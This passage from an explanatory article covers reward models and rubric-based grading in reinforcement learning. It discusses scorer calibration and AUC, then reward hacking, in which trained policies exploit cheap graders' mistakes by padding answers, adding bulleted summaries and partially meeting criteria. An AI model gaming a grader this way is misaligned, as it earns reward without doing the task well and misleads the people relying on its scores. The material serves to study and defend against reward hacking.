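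Developers often evaluate such a scorer by having it pick the best of many attempts. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that did this almost equally well, raising the share of issues solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they used the same scorers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the policy improved steadily with the first, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

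Picking the best attempt depends only on which one gets the highest score, but training uses the scores of all the attempts. Suppose the policy writes four patches, two of them correct. Here are the scores from two imaginary scorers, with the GRPO advantages in brackets:

| Patch | First scorer | Second scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 (1.13) | 0.9 (0.93) |
| Correct | 0.8 (0.85) | 0.2 (−1.67) |
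| Wrong | 0.2 (−0.85) | 0.8 (0.56) |
| Wrong | 0.1 (−1.13) | 0.7 (0.19) |

Both scorers pick a correct patch. But the second would reinforce both wrong patches and strongly discourage one of the correct ones.

Shum and colleagues identify two properties that selection can hide. One is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. The first imaginary scorer has an AUC of 1, and the second has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The AUCs of the two real scorers differed by 0.095.

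The other property is calibration, or how closely the scores match actual success rates. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. To measure the error, the researchers sort $n$ attempts into ten bins by score and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that succeeded, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. The scorer that trained well had about a third of the other's calibration error.

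The researchers argue that a perfectly calibrated scorer adds no systematic error to training, but calibration alone isn't enough. If half of all attempts succeed, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no signal for the policy to learn from. GRPO also cancels any error that shifts or stretches all the scores in a group equally. The experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of AUC, which measures how well a scorer ranks successes above failures, because the scorer with the worse AUC also had the worse calibration and the scorers were trained on different data.

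The final SWE-RM was useful as an addition to tests. Shum and colleagues added its score to a base reward of 1 for a patch that passed, 0 for one that failed and −0.5 for unfinished work. A policy trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% after training on tests alone. A policy trained on SWE-RM alone improved faster at first but gained less later. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated scorer did much worse than one trained on tests alone, scoring 21.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual compared with 33.3%.

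### Raising the rubric score without improving the answer

For open-ended requests, developers have little choice but to use language models as graders. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the data company Scale AI, describes rubric grading as a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers. The researchers used a cheap grader for training because every output needs a grade at every step, and the stronger judge they used for evaluation cost 20 times as much.

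Cheap graders make more mistakes. Another Scale AI team, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several graders with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The responses were to medical and scientific questions:

| Grader | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: agreement | Science: wrongly credited |
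|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

All three graders credited unmet criteria more often than they rejected satisfied ones. The policy can therefore earn reward by producing responses that resemble good ones closely enough to cause this mistake.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply, while the grades from the three stronger models rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

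Some of the increase could occur without new exploitation, because the grader's random mistakes make up more of the newly credited criteria as a policy runs out of real improvements. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In a code review, a grader might credit "handles empty lists and repeated values" for a program that handles only empty lists. Splitting this into two criteria would remove that source of error, and writing a test for each would remove the need for a grader.

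Better grading doesn't help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Strong models that applied the rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model, but those that judged overall quality without it preferred the original. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The researchers suggest that this happened because most criteria rewarded a response for including something. Adding claims could then earn credit, while false or unnecessary claims often weren't penalized. They describe their evidence for this as correlational. A code rubric that rewards documentation, examples and error handling would need a separate item to discourage unnecessary code.

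Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn credit on every prompt. Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random selection of each prompt's criteria at each training step. They scored all the rollouts for a prompt on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable.

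Omitting about half the rubric's criteria at each step reduced the problem but didn't solve it. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with this method, compared with 21.5 points when the rubric stayed the same. On medical questions, the method raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

Leaving out criteria at random has less effect when some of them are similar. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are missing only one time in eight. The researchers therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the results further. For code, it would make sense to keep the tests in the reward at every step, because a step without them could reward a wrong program for its presentation.

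Other researchers work on the rubric or the grader directly. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases so that they can identify when a policy begins to exploit those biases.

### Who chooses the criteria and weights?

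RLBFF takes its criteria from annotators and keeps only those on which they agree. This removes idiosyncratic tastes, but it can also remove expertise, because the method discards a comment about a security flaw if only one of three annotators mentions it. For security and correctness, a developer could instead have a specialist or a test check any defect that only one annotator reports.

The VeriCode criteria come from people who wrote linter rules and from researchers, who favoured instructions that were difficult for models. Such instructions are useful for comparing models, but they aren't necessarily what users care about most. In the work of Gaebler and colleagues, a company wrote the principles, one language model turned them into criteria, and other models supplied the rankings that determined the weights. It isn't obvious that any of these groups should decide how heavily a particular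 team comments its code.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit reward doesn't settle whose priorities a model should follow. When they increased the weight on helpfulness, the models' responses to harmful requests did more of what the user asked but became more harmful, so someone had to choose a balance. Software has similar conflicts between speed and simplicity, or between a small patch and a thorough redesign. Explicit weights at least let the people affected see the choice and argue for a different one.

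Teams could also choose some criteria for themselves. The RLBFF reward model can be given a new principle each time it is used, so one team could ask for a comment on every step and another for almost none, without collecting new preferences. But this changes only the reward, so the developer must also either train a separate policy for each team or put the team's rule in the prompt and train one policy to follow whichever rule it is given.
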